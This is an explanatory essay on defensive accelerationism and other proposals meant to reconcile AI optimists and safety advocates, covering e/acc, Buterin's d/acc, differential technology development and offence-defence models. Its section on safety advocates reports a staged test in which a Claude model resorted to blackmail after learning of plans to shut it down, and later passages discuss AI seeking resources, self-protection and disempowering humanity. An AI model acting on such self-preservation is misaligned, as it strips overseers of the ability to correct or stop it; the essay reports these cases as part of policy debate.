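# Defensive accelerationism and other proposals to unite AI optimists and safety advocates

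## The disagreement these proposals try to settle

Defensive accelerationism (d/acc) is a proposal by Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, to speed up technologies that protect people and spread power. It is the best known of several attempts since 2023 to describe a future that two hostile groups might both accept, those who want artificial intelligence (AI) to advance faster and those who fear that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Other writers have appealed to the wealth that AI could create, or to a world with room for many ways of life. The dispute is older than these proposals. It began among researchers, bloggers and investors, and by 2026 both camps were spending heavily on American elections.

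### Optimists and safety advocates in 2026

AI optimists expect AI to do far more good than harm, and they see getting it late as the greater danger. Their most radical wing is effective accelerationism (e/acc), which wants technology, especially AI, to advance as fast as possible with few or no restrictions. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, a Twitter user with the pseudonym Beff Jezos launched the movement in May 2022. Forbes later identified him as Guillaume Verdon. The name is a parody of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good it can and came to rank AI among the gravest dangers to humanity.

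The founders set out their reasoning in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They argue that the universe favours arrangements of matter that capture free energy and use it up, and that life and intelligence are such arrangements. They also count capitalism as a form of intelligence, because markets keep moving resources to whichever organisations make most use of them. They say a civilisation should let many experiments run, because selection works faster when there is more variety to select from. For this they cite Fisher's theorem, by which the average fitness of a population changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness. Regulators, in their view, work from simple models and partial information, and suppress variety in order to keep control. One reader replied beneath the essay with the example of a doctor who declines to treat a cancer patient because her decaying body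 will feed younger organisms, as the "will of the universe" requires. The objection is sound, because the fact that physics favours an outcome gives nobody a reason to want it. The complaint about regulators may still be right, but it needs an argument that doesn't depend on thermodynamics.

Most optimists don't rely on the thermodynamic argument. Vox's *The AI industry's civil war* (2026) describes mainstream accelerationism as great confidence in what AI will do for society, combined with a libertarian dislike of regulation. Tens of millions of people have cancer and some 700 million live in poverty. Accelerationists argue that if AI could end much of that suffering, everyone who slows it down condemns people to preventable illness and death. They also charge that calls for safety rules are bids for market dominance, because large companies can afford expensive safety tests and compliance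 staff and start-ups cannot. On extinction, Messer (2026) writes in *The death of humanity*, "It is not coming."

Safety advocates believe advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, up to human extinction, and want action to prevent it. Many of them worry most about misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims that its makers did not intend. Engineers train a language model on vast amounts of text, and it picks up patterns that nobody chose and nobody can fully understand. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, fears that some of these patterns could turn harmful. His company's experiments lend this fear some support. In a staged test, one of Anthropic's Claude models resorted to blackmail after learning of plans to shut it down. Amodei also fears that people could misuse AI even if it has no bad aims of its own. A lone attacker could use it to engineer a virus in a basement, and an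 authoritarian state could use it to analyse every conversation in the country and field robot soldiers that never refuse to fire on the public.

Safety advocates differ widely in how much restraint they want. Amodei asks for mandatory transparency now and stronger rules if evidence of specific dangers accumulates, while Anthropic continues to build AI. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, told NPR's Kaste (2025) that time was running out to stop a superhuman AI from wiping out humanity.

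Few people hold either extreme view. NPR's guide to the factions, KBIA's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026), describes a range of competing voices rather than two opposing sides, and the news agency AFP, in eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026), found "a cautious middle" that includes Google, Microsoft and Amazon. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), most people find AI only modestly useful, like a cleverer search engine. Even people and companies known for taking one side have mixed positions. Bayeslord, another of e/acc's pseudonymous founders, insisted that the movement supports work on aligning AI with human welfare and objects only to being guided by fear. Senator Ted Cruz, one of Washington's most vocal advocates of beating China to advanced AI, called the risks "dangerous and frightening" in September 2026. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge to stop training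 stronger models if their abilities outpaced its understanding of them, and blamed competition and the lack of regulation.

### October and November 2023

The view of the AI debate as a contest between two camps became more entrenched over a few weeks in late 2023. Safety advocates had led the debate earlier that year. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit focused on catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months on systems stronger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. In May leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement on the "risk of extinction from AI".

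Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, replied on 16 October with *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023). He argues that growth has only three sources: more people, more natural resources and better technology. Populations in rich countries are shrinking and resources are limited, which leaves technology. He thinks markets are the best way to direct it because buyers and sellers hold knowledge that a central planner cannot gather. He also argues that markets spread the gains, citing an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that inventors keep about 2% of the value they create. He calls AI a "universal problem solver" and says that any slowdown in its development will cause deaths, and that blocking an AI that could have prevented deaths is "a form of murder". He says a "demoralization campaign" has run for sixty years under names including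 existential risk, tech ethics, and trust and safety.

Optimists argue that technology has made people richer and healthier for three centuries, so AI, as a technology, will too. Safety advocates mostly accept this record but deny that it carries over to AI, since no earlier machine could form aims of its own or outthink the people who ran it. Andreessen asserts that humans will always be "the masters of technology", but he gives no reason why that should hold for a machine more intelligent than people.

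A month later, on Friday 17 November, the board of OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying publicly only that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 500 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and by the following Tuesday Altman had his job back. In *A tale of two camps*, Goudarzi (2023) relays the interpretation that soon prevailed in the press, that techno-optimists keen to sell products were struggling against colleagues who feared for humanity. Some accelerationists saw it that way at once. The Independent reported that the young AI entrepreneur Christian Lewis told his followers "We really are at war now" eight hours after the dismissal.

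Later evidence does not fit that reading well. According to the Associated Press report *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026), former board member Helen Toner testified in the 2026 trial over Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that there was "no one single cause". She described a pattern of behavior involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever confirmed that he had written the board a memo alleging a "consistent pattern of lying". Worry about dangerous AI may have increased the board's distrust, but the testimony was about Altman's conduct. At the time, though, many people saw the events as a clash between two ideologies, and Buterin had both the manifesto and the OpenAI dispute in mind when he introduced d/acc on 27 November in *My techno-optimism* (2023).

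### Five separate disagreements

Talk of two camps runs together at least five questions, and a person's answer to one does not fix the answer to the next.

People differ most visibly over how likely a catastrophe is. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist who has warned about AI for two decades, argues that a sufficiently powerful AI would wipe out humanity. Anthropic's head of alignment science put the chance that AI kills humanity within the next ten years at over 10%. Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with two of the most prominent scientists now warning about AI, thinks such warnings are overblown. The debate can be bitter. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, called the psychologist's public writing on the subject "dishonorable".

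AI optimists and safety advocates largely agree on how soon powerful AI will arrive, and sceptics disagree with both. *The “public debate” about AI is confusing for the general public* therefore presents the debate as three-sided. "Boosters" and "doomers" both think that something like human-level AI could be a few years off, while "realists" think both groups are distracting people from present harms. Timing matters for any compromise because a plan to build protective technology is worth little if the danger arrives first.

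The two sides also disagree about delaying AI. Optimists point to the people who would die waiting for its benefits. Safety advocates can accept the optimists' estimate of those deaths and reply that extinction would be worse than a cure arriving ten years late. A rough calculation shows how much the case for delay depends on the risk of extinction. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year. On the generous assumption that AI would have prevented all of those deaths, a year's delay would lose 0.75% of the people alive, so it is worthwhile if it cuts the chance of extinction by more than 0.75 percentage points. Someone who thinks a year of safety work would reduce the risk from 10% to 9% should therefore favour the delay. Someone who puts the total risk at 0.5% should oppose it, because even eliminating that risk would not make up for the deaths. The two could reach these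 opposite conclusions while valuing lives equally and agreeing on everything AI could cure. The calculation leaves out future generations, which would strengthen the case for delay, and rivals who would use the year to get ahead, which would weaken it.

Dislike of concentrated control may be the most widely shared sentiment in the debate, though people draw opposite policies from it. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reduced the blueprints that AI companies were sending to Washington to one dispute, whether safety comes from spreading powerful AI or from containing it. Andreessen distrusts any central authority and lists regulatory capture (an industry's control over its own regulators) and monopoly among his enemies. Many safety advocates would rather have a government in charge than nobody, but they also distrust concentrated power. Amodei, for example, fears an all-seeing state. Even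 Altman testified that OpenAI's founders thought powerful AI should not be "under the control of any one person".

The last disagreement is over whether humans must stay in charge, and the accelerationists themselves are divided on it. In its founding notes, e/acc declares "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" for intelligence, and likens the wish to keep civilisation in human form to the old belief that the sun goes round the earth. Andreessen names Beff Jezos first among his "patron saints", yet he also writes that all the machines work for us. Better evidence could in principle narrow the disputes over the odds, the timing and the cost of delay, but not this one, because a person who is content for machines to succeed humanity has not made a factual mistake.

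Andreessen and Amodei both expect AI to become enormously powerful, and both fear authoritarian states and want democracies to be strong. Amodei shares some of Andreessen's suspicion of regulators and wants rules that "impose the least burden necessary to get the job done". They disagree about whether AI systems might turn on their makers, and therefore about whether the state should require companies to test for it. That disagreement was enough to lead them to back rival political funds. By March 2026, Vox reported, accelerationists had put $100 million into a group that backs candidates who would override state AI laws, and Anthropic had put $20 million into an opposing group.

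### What a bridge might achieve

A bridging vision is a picture of a good future meant to be acceptable to both AI optimists and safety advocates. The proposals take three main forms, each starting from a different part of the disagreement. Buterin's d/acc would steer technology toward defence, offering optimists progress without a central controller and safety advocates protection against the worst uses. The second form, abundance, promises that AI can make everyone so rich that fighting over the proceeds is no longer worthwhile. This builds on the optimists' own hopes (Andreessen already believes in "making everyone rich") and gives rivals a reason not to race recklessly. The third form, pluralism, leaves room for many futures, so that people who want to merge with machines and people who want nothing to do with them need not agree on how to live. None of the three directly addresses how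 likely a catastrophe is. Each depends on people being able to act together without settling that question, or on lowering the risk enough that the question matters less.

These proposals can succeed in different ways. The hardest is to get someone who had publicly taken a side before encountering the proposal to change their answer to one of the five questions. It is easier to build a coalition whose members keep their beliefs but find something they all want done. For example, more than 1,100 employees of competing AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 for tools to "deliberately pace" AI development, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), and they did not have to agree on the odds of extinction to sign.

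The proposal may also only supply a label for people who already agreed. Labels spread easily in this debate. Technology investors and founders added "e/acc" to their online names as a sign of solidarity, and The Independent found that the movement's supporters felt no need to agree on every point so long as they shared an enemy. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* more harshly describes both effective altruism and e/acc as easy ways to brand oneself a deep thinker. Masley (2026) admits in *Thinking about the future of AI shouldn’t feel like choosing options* that he is drawn to beliefs about AI by the kind of person they would make him. A label can still help scattered people find one another and raise money. But a newcomer who writes "d/acc" in a profile might have changed their mind, joined an alliance or merely found a name for an old opinion, and only what they said beforehand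 can show which.

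## The argument for speeding up defence

Andreessen's manifesto treats technology as a single thing that a society can have more or less of. Buterin's reply, *My techno-optimism*, relies on a distinction between technologies, some of which protect people from others. He argues for d/acc in stages, and an accelerationist could accept the early ones with few concessions.

### From technology in general to AI

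Buterin starts with life expectancy. It rose enormously over the last century in rich and poor countries alike, and on a chart the world wars and the Spanish flu look small beside the overall climb. He therefore argues that delaying technology leads to deaths. He distrusts even a slowdown confined to one industry, because industries depend on one another.

Pollution complicates this record. London's air was deadly in 1952 and is far cleaner now, the ozone layer has been recovering for decades, and solar power has become cheap. Buterin says that one version of a civilisation's technology often causes a problem and the next version fixes it. But he insists that people had to make this happen. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol to save the ozone layer, and decades of worry about the climate persuaded engineers to work on solar panels and states to pay for the research. He concludes that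 the direction of technology matters as well as its speed, and that "the formula of 'maximize profit'" will not lead to the right direction on its own. His examples support this for harms that fall on people other than the polluter, where economists would expect markets to fail anyway. These harms were also slow, so people could watch them for years before acting.

Buterin treats AI as an exception that needs special care. He puts it in a much smaller class of events, such as humans overtaking monkeys, rather than with the printing press or the aeroplane. He argues that a very capable system would have reason to gather resources and protect itself whatever its final goal, and that humans use resources and threaten its safety. He cites a 2022 survey in which machine learning researchers on average put the chance that AI kills everyone at 5 to 10%. He calls the whole hypothesis speculative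 but thinks it is "worth worrying at least a little bit" about.

Two of Buterin's other fears don't depend on extinction. One is that humans become pets. When he asked people for a fictional future with superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field) that they would want to live in, most named Iain Banks's Culture novels, and he notes that in them the machines make every important decision. The other is tyranny, which Amodei fears too. Old empires could not watch everyone, but Buterin reasons that if 500 employees can serve a hundred million ChatGPT users, a similar number of officials with AI could control a country. The tyranny argument is more useful for winning over accelerationists, because a libertarian who thinks extinction is science fiction can still be frightened by it.

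Buterin worries about the proposed remedies for AI risk nearly as much as about the risk itself. When he was writing, OpenAI's board, designed as a check on a risky company, had just dismissed Sam Altman without explaining its decision and then failed to keep him out. Buterin thinks too many plans involve "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power". He favours speeding up defence as a way to reduce risk without such a group.

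### Why defence and freedom go together

Switzerland gives its cantons great power and decides major questions by referendum. Buterin credits both its mountains and clever politics for its survival. Similar terrain helped the anarchist societies of Zomia, the highlands of South-East Asia, keep their independence, and the sea did the same for island states. He finds the opposite of good government on the open Eurasian steppe, where any army could ride in. When attack is easy, people either fight constantly or submit to whoever can protect them.

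Buterin's argument from geography is suggestive, but it is weak proof because he picked the cases. The medieval castle is an awkward case for it, since castles were an excellent defensive technology and kept lords in power over peasants. Buterin addresses this in his follow-up essay, *d/acc* (2025), where he says he wants defence like Switzerland's, not like that of feudal lords. Unlike a mountain range, which protects everyone who lives behind it, a castle protects its owner and gives him a hold over everyone outside who needs shelter. The technology in d/acc therefore has to be decentralized as well as defensive.

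He draws a second reason for linking the two from an experiment in crowdfunding. Gitcoin Grants, a scheme in the Ethereum community, divided money among projects according to how many people backed each one. When some of it went to Twitter influencers whom many members disliked, Buterin proposed letting donors pay to reduce a project's share. People hated the idea. He concluded that groups without a leader reward good behaviour fairly well but struggle to punish bad behaviour, which is why even democratic organisations leave punishment to a central board. Every harm that a society has to police therefore centralises power, and protective technology reduces the amount of policing needed. With secure computers, states have less need of shady diplomacy to catch each hacker, and with faster vaccines they have less reason to pursue people who spread a disease.

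### Four fields

Buterin divides defence into physical and digital. He splits physical defence into large-scale and microscopic, and digital defence by whether reasonable people can easily agree on who the attacker is.

His preferred example of large-scale physical defence is infrastructure that keeps working when supply lines fail. He expects broken supply chains to cause more deaths in a nuclear war than the blast and initial radiation, and to account for most of the total. Starlink, the satellite internet service that kept Ukraine connected after Russia's invasion, is one example of such infrastructure, though an imperfect one by his own standard because one company runs it.

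In biology, he wants to make airborne disease as rare as cholera became after engineers cleaned up city water in the nineteenth century. Air filtering is the simplest tool. Balvi, a fund that grew out of a cryptocurrency windfall in 2021, has paid for filtering and air monitoring in India, Sri Lanka and the United States, and requires its grantees to publish their work as open source. He also wants people around the world to have self-administered vaccines or other preventive drugs within a month of a pandemic starting.

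For cyber defence he turns to his own field, cryptography. A zero-knowledge proof lets someone prove one fact without revealing anything else. They could prove, for example, that they hold a valid passport from a given country without disclosing whose it is. A website could use this to keep out spammers and automated accounts while letting real users stay anonymous. Thousands of people had already used a ticketing application built on such proofs at an Ethereum conference.

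Defence of information covers fraud and falsehood, where people can disagree about who the attacker is. One of Buterin's examples is a cryptocurrency wallet that explains what a user is about to sign and blocks known scam sites. He also includes prediction markets, in which people bet on events so that the price serves as a forecast, and Community Notes, the fact-checking system on Twitter. He admits to some "shoehorning" here, because tools that help well-meaning people agree do not really defend them against anyone.

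### An epidemic in numbers

Buterin's *d/acc* opens with a story about an outbreak in 2042. Laboratories sequence the virus within days, and pocket air testers can detect it after a software update. Most people do nothing unusual and rely on filtered air. About 60% follow a simple protocol of putting on a mask when the tester beeps and staying at home after a positive test. Each case infects fewer than one other person on average, and the disease is gone in two months, though it was five times worse than Covid in simulations.

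Suppose each case infects 3 others when nobody takes precautions, air filtering halves that to 1.5, and people who follow the protocol pass on 70% fewer infections. If 60% of people follow it, spread falls by a further 42% (0.6 × 0.7). Each case then infects 1.5 × 0.58 = 0.87 others on average, and the outbreak shrinks because this is below 1.

| Measures | New infections per case | New cases in the tenth round, starting from 100 |
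|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 5.9 million |
| Protocol only | 1.74 | about 25,400 |
| Filtering only | 1.5 | about 5,800 |
| Both | 0.87 | about 25 |

Neither measure stops the disease alone, but filters reduce the number of people who have to cooperate. Without filters, 95% of people would have to follow the protocol for each case to infect fewer than one other person. With filters, 48% is enough. A government can ask for voluntary cooperation to reach 48%, but it would be tempted to use the police to reach 95%.

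The calculation multiplies the two effects, which assumes that filters work about as well where people who follow the protocol spend their time as where people who ignore it do. It also assumes that the two groups mix at random and that tests detect the virus before a person has infected others. If those who ignore the protocol mostly met each other, the disease would keep growing among them at up to 1.5 infections per case. The calculation is pessimistic in assuming that nobody is immune at the start and that masks do not protect the wearer. If filters cut spread by only a third, each case infects 1.16 others on average and the outbreak grows. Even with the filters and protocol as assumed, the method fails against any disease whose cases would otherwise infect more than about 3.4 others, and measles is several times more contagious than that.

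Someone must also install the filters years in advance. If owners won't, a state could require it through building codes. That would still be compulsion, but it would apply to landlords instead of the sick, and most people would probably find it much easier to accept than a curfew.

### Leaving one element out

Buterin uses *d/acc* to define his position by what happens without each of its parts.

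Some people want decentralized technology and care little whether it favours defence or attack. A few use the label d/acc while describing their focus as "OFFENSE". Buterin grants that spreading AI widely may prevent one group's dictatorship. But he argues that in a world where attack is easy, catastrophe is a constant danger, and eventually someone will offer protection and hold power permanently. He adds that distributing AI among many owners doesn't stop AI systems from disempowering humanity.

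Others will accept central control in exchange for protection. Buterin's extreme example is a scenario by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" that uploads video and audio for machines to interpret. Buterin argues that central authorities are often the source of the danger. He points to Covid, which may have come from government-funded virus research, and to the World Health Organization, which took years to acknowledge that the disease was airborne. The second example is stronger evidence because the laboratory origin remains unproven.

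People who want decentralized defence without acceleration can only try to slow technology down. They give up some progress, and unless they control everyone, whoever cheats gets ahead. Buterin concedes that restraint has worked in places, above all against the spread of nuclear weapons, but says it "cannot work forever". In *Differential Technology Development*, the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg reviewed attempts to restrain technologies from margarine to nuclear weapons. He found that bans tend to hold when a technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when a single body can impose and enforce them, though none held completely. The most advanced AI needs such facilities, but many people want it. Buterin's later idea of a temporary cut in computing power relies on those facilities being visible.

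### The harder case of superintelligence

The four fields would make sense even without AI, and Buterin acknowledges that they don't deal with superintelligence, which he calls "the big elephant in the room". He considers three ways of handling it.

Many safety advocates want a single international body to build advanced AI, or at least control it. Buterin thinks people would never trust such a body. In nine online polls, he asked whether respondents would prefer a monopoly on advanced AI with a ten-year head start or a ten-year delay for everyone. Delay won all nine, seven of them by at least two to one. The scientist Michael Nielsen (2023) cautions in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* that Buterin's followers tend to like decentralized alternatives to state currency, so their dislike of monopolies is unsurprising. Still, the polls show that part of the audience Buterin hoped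 to recruit preferred a long delay to central control, although optimists regard delay as deadly.

Another route is to have many rival AIs, so that none can dominate. Buterin disagrees with his own side on this, citing his experience with Ethereum. Ethereum has tried for years to keep any one program from running most of its network, and the largest program's share fell from above 70% to below 45% only because people worked at it. An AI that could improve itself might pull ahead of its rivals faster than anyone could respond. Nielsen agrees, and notes that information industries often end with one winner.

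The remaining option is for humans to merge with AI. Developers would first build AI as a tool that a person steers constantly, as an artist does with image-editing software. Brain-computer interfaces, devices that link the brain directly to a machine, would then tighten the connection, and eventually people might upload their minds to computers. Buterin admits that the later stages "get weird". He also likes the plan because it gives AI developers something to do, whereas safety advocates mostly tell them to stop. The plan will not attract everyone, because it has no place in its final stage for people who want humans to stay both in charge and unchanged, though it improves their chance of surviving until then.

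### Where the idea came from

Sandberg finds an early forerunner in the Mohists of ancient China, who tried to dissuade rulers from aggression and taught threatened cities how to withstand a siege. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) supplied the modern term, differential technological development. Bostrom doubted that any ban on a profitable technology could be complete, and with something like a self-replicating nanobot a single breach could be fatal. But he thought governments and funders could still influence the order in which technologies arrive, holding back dangerous ones and speeding up useful ones, especially those that make other technologies less dangerous. His main example was nanotechnology, where he argued that defences should be in place before many powers can attack. For biology he listed vaccines, protective gear and sensors, much as Buterin would two decades later.

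Bostrom's politics were very different. He counted surveillance among the technologies most worth promoting, because it makes rules easier to enforce. He thought advances that help attack and defence equally were good if made by "countries we identify as responsible", and he was willing to consider a pre-emptive strike on a country that refused to regulate nanotechnology. He also wanted superintelligence early because it might help against other dangers, though few people today would call building it a protective measure. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) finds the inclusion of superintelligence remarkable, and suspects that what counts as protective depends on what people fear at the time.

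The idea stayed within a small community for years, until Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) brought it to mainstream research policy in *Differential technology development*. Their motivating case was climate change, where governments advanced low-emission technologies ahead of dirtier alternatives. They proposed doing the same across a portfolio of technologies, delaying those that increase risk and advancing three kinds that reduce it. Sandberg, a co-author, gives examples of each. Safety technologies change the dangerous thing itself, as code locks do for nuclear warheads. Defensive technologies, such as seat belts, protect people without changing it. Substitutes replace it, as other chemicals replaced those that destroyed ozone. The approach works only if someone can foresee what a technology will do and can change when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues conclude that both are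 sometimes possible.

Sandberg adds an argument that supports Buterin's case. Holding back a dangerous technology requires everyone to refrain, so the chance of failure rises with the number of people able to build it. With a protective technology, the chance of success rises with the number of potential funders, because one can be enough even if all the others misjudge it. Balvi, for example, could pay for air filters without anyone's permission.

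Buterin told effective altruists that d/acc is "a re-branding" of differential technology development with more stress on liberal and democratic values, but he changed more than that. In addition to Bostrom's question of whether a technology makes the world safer, he considers who ends up holding power, which rules out surveillance and any reliance on responsible countries. He gave the idea a name modelled on e/acc and addressed it to people who build things for a living, whereas earlier authors had written mainly for funders and governments. Bostrom and Sandbrink's group wanted to slow dangerous technology as well as speed up the protective kind, but in 2023 Buterin offered little on slowing beyond a vague wish that nobody build risky forms of superintelligence. He conceded this in *d/acc* and called it the most compelling criticism he had received.

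Researchers have since cited his essay alongside older work. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) cites Sandbrink, Buterin and Nielsen for the claim that the order in which technologies arrive has significant consequences, and warns that automated AI research could produce offensive abilities before the defences against them. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) applies the principle to access to AI, with options ranging from promoting its use among cyber defenders to denying access by default.

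### What each side gets

Buterin makes concessions to both optimists and safety advocates. For optimists, he writes that the costs of even a decade of delay are "incredibly high", and that on earlier technologies "the pessimists have invariably turned out wrong". He calls the American drug regulator far too conservative and tells accelerationists that d/acc is "a subspecies of e/acc", only more selective. For safety advocates, he writes that a hostile superintelligence "may well leave no survivors" and that human intention has to steer technology. He also tentatively asks whether agreements "banning extremely advanced AI research outright" might prove more popular than licensing it. Libertarians have to accept some government intervention if changes in culture aren't enough.

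The proposal offers more to optimists than to safety advocates. Optimists can go on building under its programme, and an accelerationist could adopt all four fields without giving up any AI project. Safety advocates get agreement about the danger, but in 2023 the proposal gave them no means of stopping anyone from creating it.

Nielsen was a very sympathetic reader of Buterin's essay. He dislikes arguments for slowing technology but also fears catastrophe, and he praised how the essay handles tensions that proponents of other visions deny. Yet he wrote that d/acc needed "some creative extension" before he would embrace it.

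One of Nielsen's doubts is about money. Buterin tells developers to build profitable things that also protect people, but safety is often a public good. Its benefits go largely to people who never pay for it, so companies supply too little of it. Nielsen cites the Covid vaccine, whose makers captured almost none of the value they created. He thinks the world would be better off in the long run if they had earned ten times the profit. Buterin did not explain in his 2023 essay how the market should change. Some investors have tried to address the problem. In the introduction to its interview with Buterin, the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours advertised a programme that paid founders' living expenses for 12 weeks while they explored ideas for defensive companies, in return for an option to invest $250,000. About a year after his first essay, Buterin conceded in *d/acc* that removing central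 points of control "inherently frustrates many traditional business models", because a company usually earns money by controlling something. He now wants communities to fund such work collectively, and is testing a method in which jurors compare pairs of projects and AI models extend their judgements to the rest.

Nielsen also doubts that anyone can reliably sort technologies into protective and dangerous. Buterin expects the distinction to be unclear only in borderline cases, as with a word like "freedom", but Nielsen thinks it is unclear in central ones too. A missile shield seems purely defensive, yet a country that has one may feel safer striking first. Brain-computer interfaces are a bigger problem for d/acc, because the essay's plan for superintelligence depends on them. Nielsen has heard well-informed people call them obviously defensive, since they might let humans keep up with AI,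 and others call them obviously offensive, since a company or a state could use them to influence minds. The category seems to work best for simple devices that act directly on a known harm, such as air filters, and Sandberg reaches much the same conclusion.

Nielsen is also uneasy about who holds the tools. He notes that anyone may modify open-source software in principle but almost nobody can in practice, so even decentralized technology tends to shift power from the public to its makers.

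His main worry is what he calls recipes for ruin, cheap and simple instructions that would let a small group do catastrophic damage. If none exist, he thinks d/acc is very sensible. If some do, and no defence works against them, the only protection may be never to discover them, and d/acc offers no guidance on how to avoid doing so. A year later, in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) observes that people who fear extinction from technology tend to assume such recipes exist, while people who dismiss the fear tend to assume they don't. He attributes this to training, because physicists and chemists have a feeling for how much power lies hidden in matter and economists mostly don't. If he is right, how much readers expect from d/acc will depend heavily on which assumption they already hold.

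## Whether defence can keep up with advanced AI

Nielsen's question about recipes for ruin concerns the offence-defence balance, or how easy it is to attack compared with how easy it is to defend. Buterin's proposal, d/acc, depends on people's choices about what to build shifting that balance toward defence faster than AI shifts it toward attack. If those choices can't do that, d/acc has little to offer safety advocates.

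### Why better AI can help either side

A defender has to close every gap, because an attacker needs only one. But a defender can sometimes copy a protection to everyone with almost no effort, and can look for gaps before an attack. All of this is true of software, and a simple calculation shows how these factors interact as AI improves.

Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender with equally good AI search it separately. Each has the same chance of finding any given flaw, and the attacker can use only those the defender has missed. If each side finds 10% of the flaws, the attacker has 9 to use (100 × 0.1 × 0.9). If each finds half, it has 25. If each finds 99%, it has about 1, because the defender has fixed almost everything.

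| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if everyone installs the fixes | Average per user if half never install them |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 49.5 |
| 99% | 1 | 50 |

Better AI helps attackers at first. It later helps defenders if everyone installs security fixes, but keeps helping attackers if half the users never do. This is a simplification, because programmers keep adding new code with new flaws. Still, two people can agree on how good AI will become and disagree about who gains, because one is thinking of a well-run technology company and the other of a hospital with ten-year-old computers.

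### A model in which faster science favours defenders

Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, asks whether speeding up science does more good than harm if it also lets small groups engineer deadly viruses sooner. In an appendix, Clancy argues that faster science should make people safer because defenders tend to work with newer tools than attackers. New technology is expensive at first, so large organisations get it before small ones. Few people want to cause mass death, so groups with that aim tend to be small and have to recruit in secret. A vaccine maker can advertise for staff, raise money openly and ask the world's experts for criticism.

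In the model, the stock of technological capabilities grows at a rate g each year. Large organisations can use a new capability at once, and small ones wait T years for it. A share s of capabilities is protective and a share o is offensive. If large organisations have A capabilities in a given year, small ones have A/(1+g)^T. Clancy assumes that only small organisations attack, so the ratio of protective to offensive capabilities is

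sA ÷ (oA/(1+g)^T) = (s/o) × (1+g)^T

This rises with g, even if most discoveries help attack more than defence, because a wait of T years leaves attackers further behind when science moves faster.

AI may let small groups skip part of the wait. Clancy supposes that it gives them a share x of the capabilities that only large organisations would otherwise have. They then hold A/(1+g)^T + x(A − A/(1+g)^T), and the ratio becomes

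s ÷ (o × [(1 − x)/(1+g)^T + x])

The appendix has 1 in place of the final x, apparently by mistake. The definitions imply x, and only x makes the formula match the simpler one when AI gives small groups nothing.

The table shows the defenders' advantage as a multiple of s/o when small groups normally wait 20 years.

| Share of the gap that AI closes (x) | Science grows 3% a year | Science grows 10% a year | Limit, however fast science grows |
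|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.81 | 6.73 | none |
| 0.1 | 1.67 | 4.28 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 1.29 | 1.74 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If AI closes half the gap, the advantage falls from 1.81 to 1.29. Faster scientific growth cannot then raise it above 2, because the limit is 1/x, where x is the share of the gap that AI closes. With x at 0.5, more than tripling the growth rate of science raises the advantage about as much as cutting x to 0.1 and keeping growth unchanged. AI might also shorten the time small groups take to catch up. If that time fell from 20 years to 5 and science grew by 9% a year, the advantage would be only 1.54 even with x at zero.

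The model could support an accelerationist's case. It gives a reason to expect that general progress helps defenders, and it does not require anyone to sort technologies into protective and dangerous ones, a step Nielsen thought unreliable. But it counts capabilities without weighing them, so a weapon with no remedy counts the same as a minor one. It also assumes that large organisations never attack, yet Buterin's tyrant, with a few hundred officials and an AI, would be a large organisation, and so would a state at war. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* notes that some scholars think mutual deterrence can keep the peace between states with terrible weapons, while others dispute this. Deterrence is little help against a terrorist whom nobody can identify.

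The model is also in tension with Buterin's wish to spread power. In it, defenders are safe because large organisations are ahead, and decentralizing technology shortens their lead. He can answer that he wants to spread only protective tools, which means raising s relative to o. But the model holds both shares fixed, so it cannot show whether anyone can do this.

Clancy's estimates suggest that general acceleration isn't enough. Speeding up science by a year brings the danger forward, adding a year of exposure to it. On Clancy's assumptions, the dangerous period lasts about 50 years on average before something such as transformative AI ends it, so the yearly risk of extinction would have to fall by about 2% to make up for the extra year. Clancy estimates that a year of science cuts ordinary mortality risks by about 0.26%. To break even, science would need to be roughly eight times as effective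 against engineered pandemics as against ordinary causes of death. If the period lasted only ten years, the yearly risk would have to fall by about 10%. This is a better argument for d/acc than for e/acc, because research aimed at a particular danger might achieve such a reduction, while research in general probably won't.

### Software and encryption

Giving defenders a head start is one way to keep x low. Under differential access, an AI developer whose model can find serious flaws in code gives access first to trusted defenders, such as the maintainers of widely used open-source software. In the example of the program with 100 flaws, suppose the defender's newer model finds 90% of them and the attacker's older one finds half. The attacker then has 5 flaws to use instead of 25. The benefit lasts only if defenders install the fixes before attackers get an equally good model.

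The clearest success so far involved a system not yet in use. HAWK was a candidate American standard for digital signatures, the codes that prove who sent a message, and it had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, that its Claude Mythos Preview model and one researcher had found an attack that effectively halved HAWK's key strength. Each bit of strength doubles the attacker's work, so halving the strength reduces the work to its square root. Finding the attack took 60 hours of the model's time and about $100,000 in usage costs. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, and no bank or government had to replace anything.

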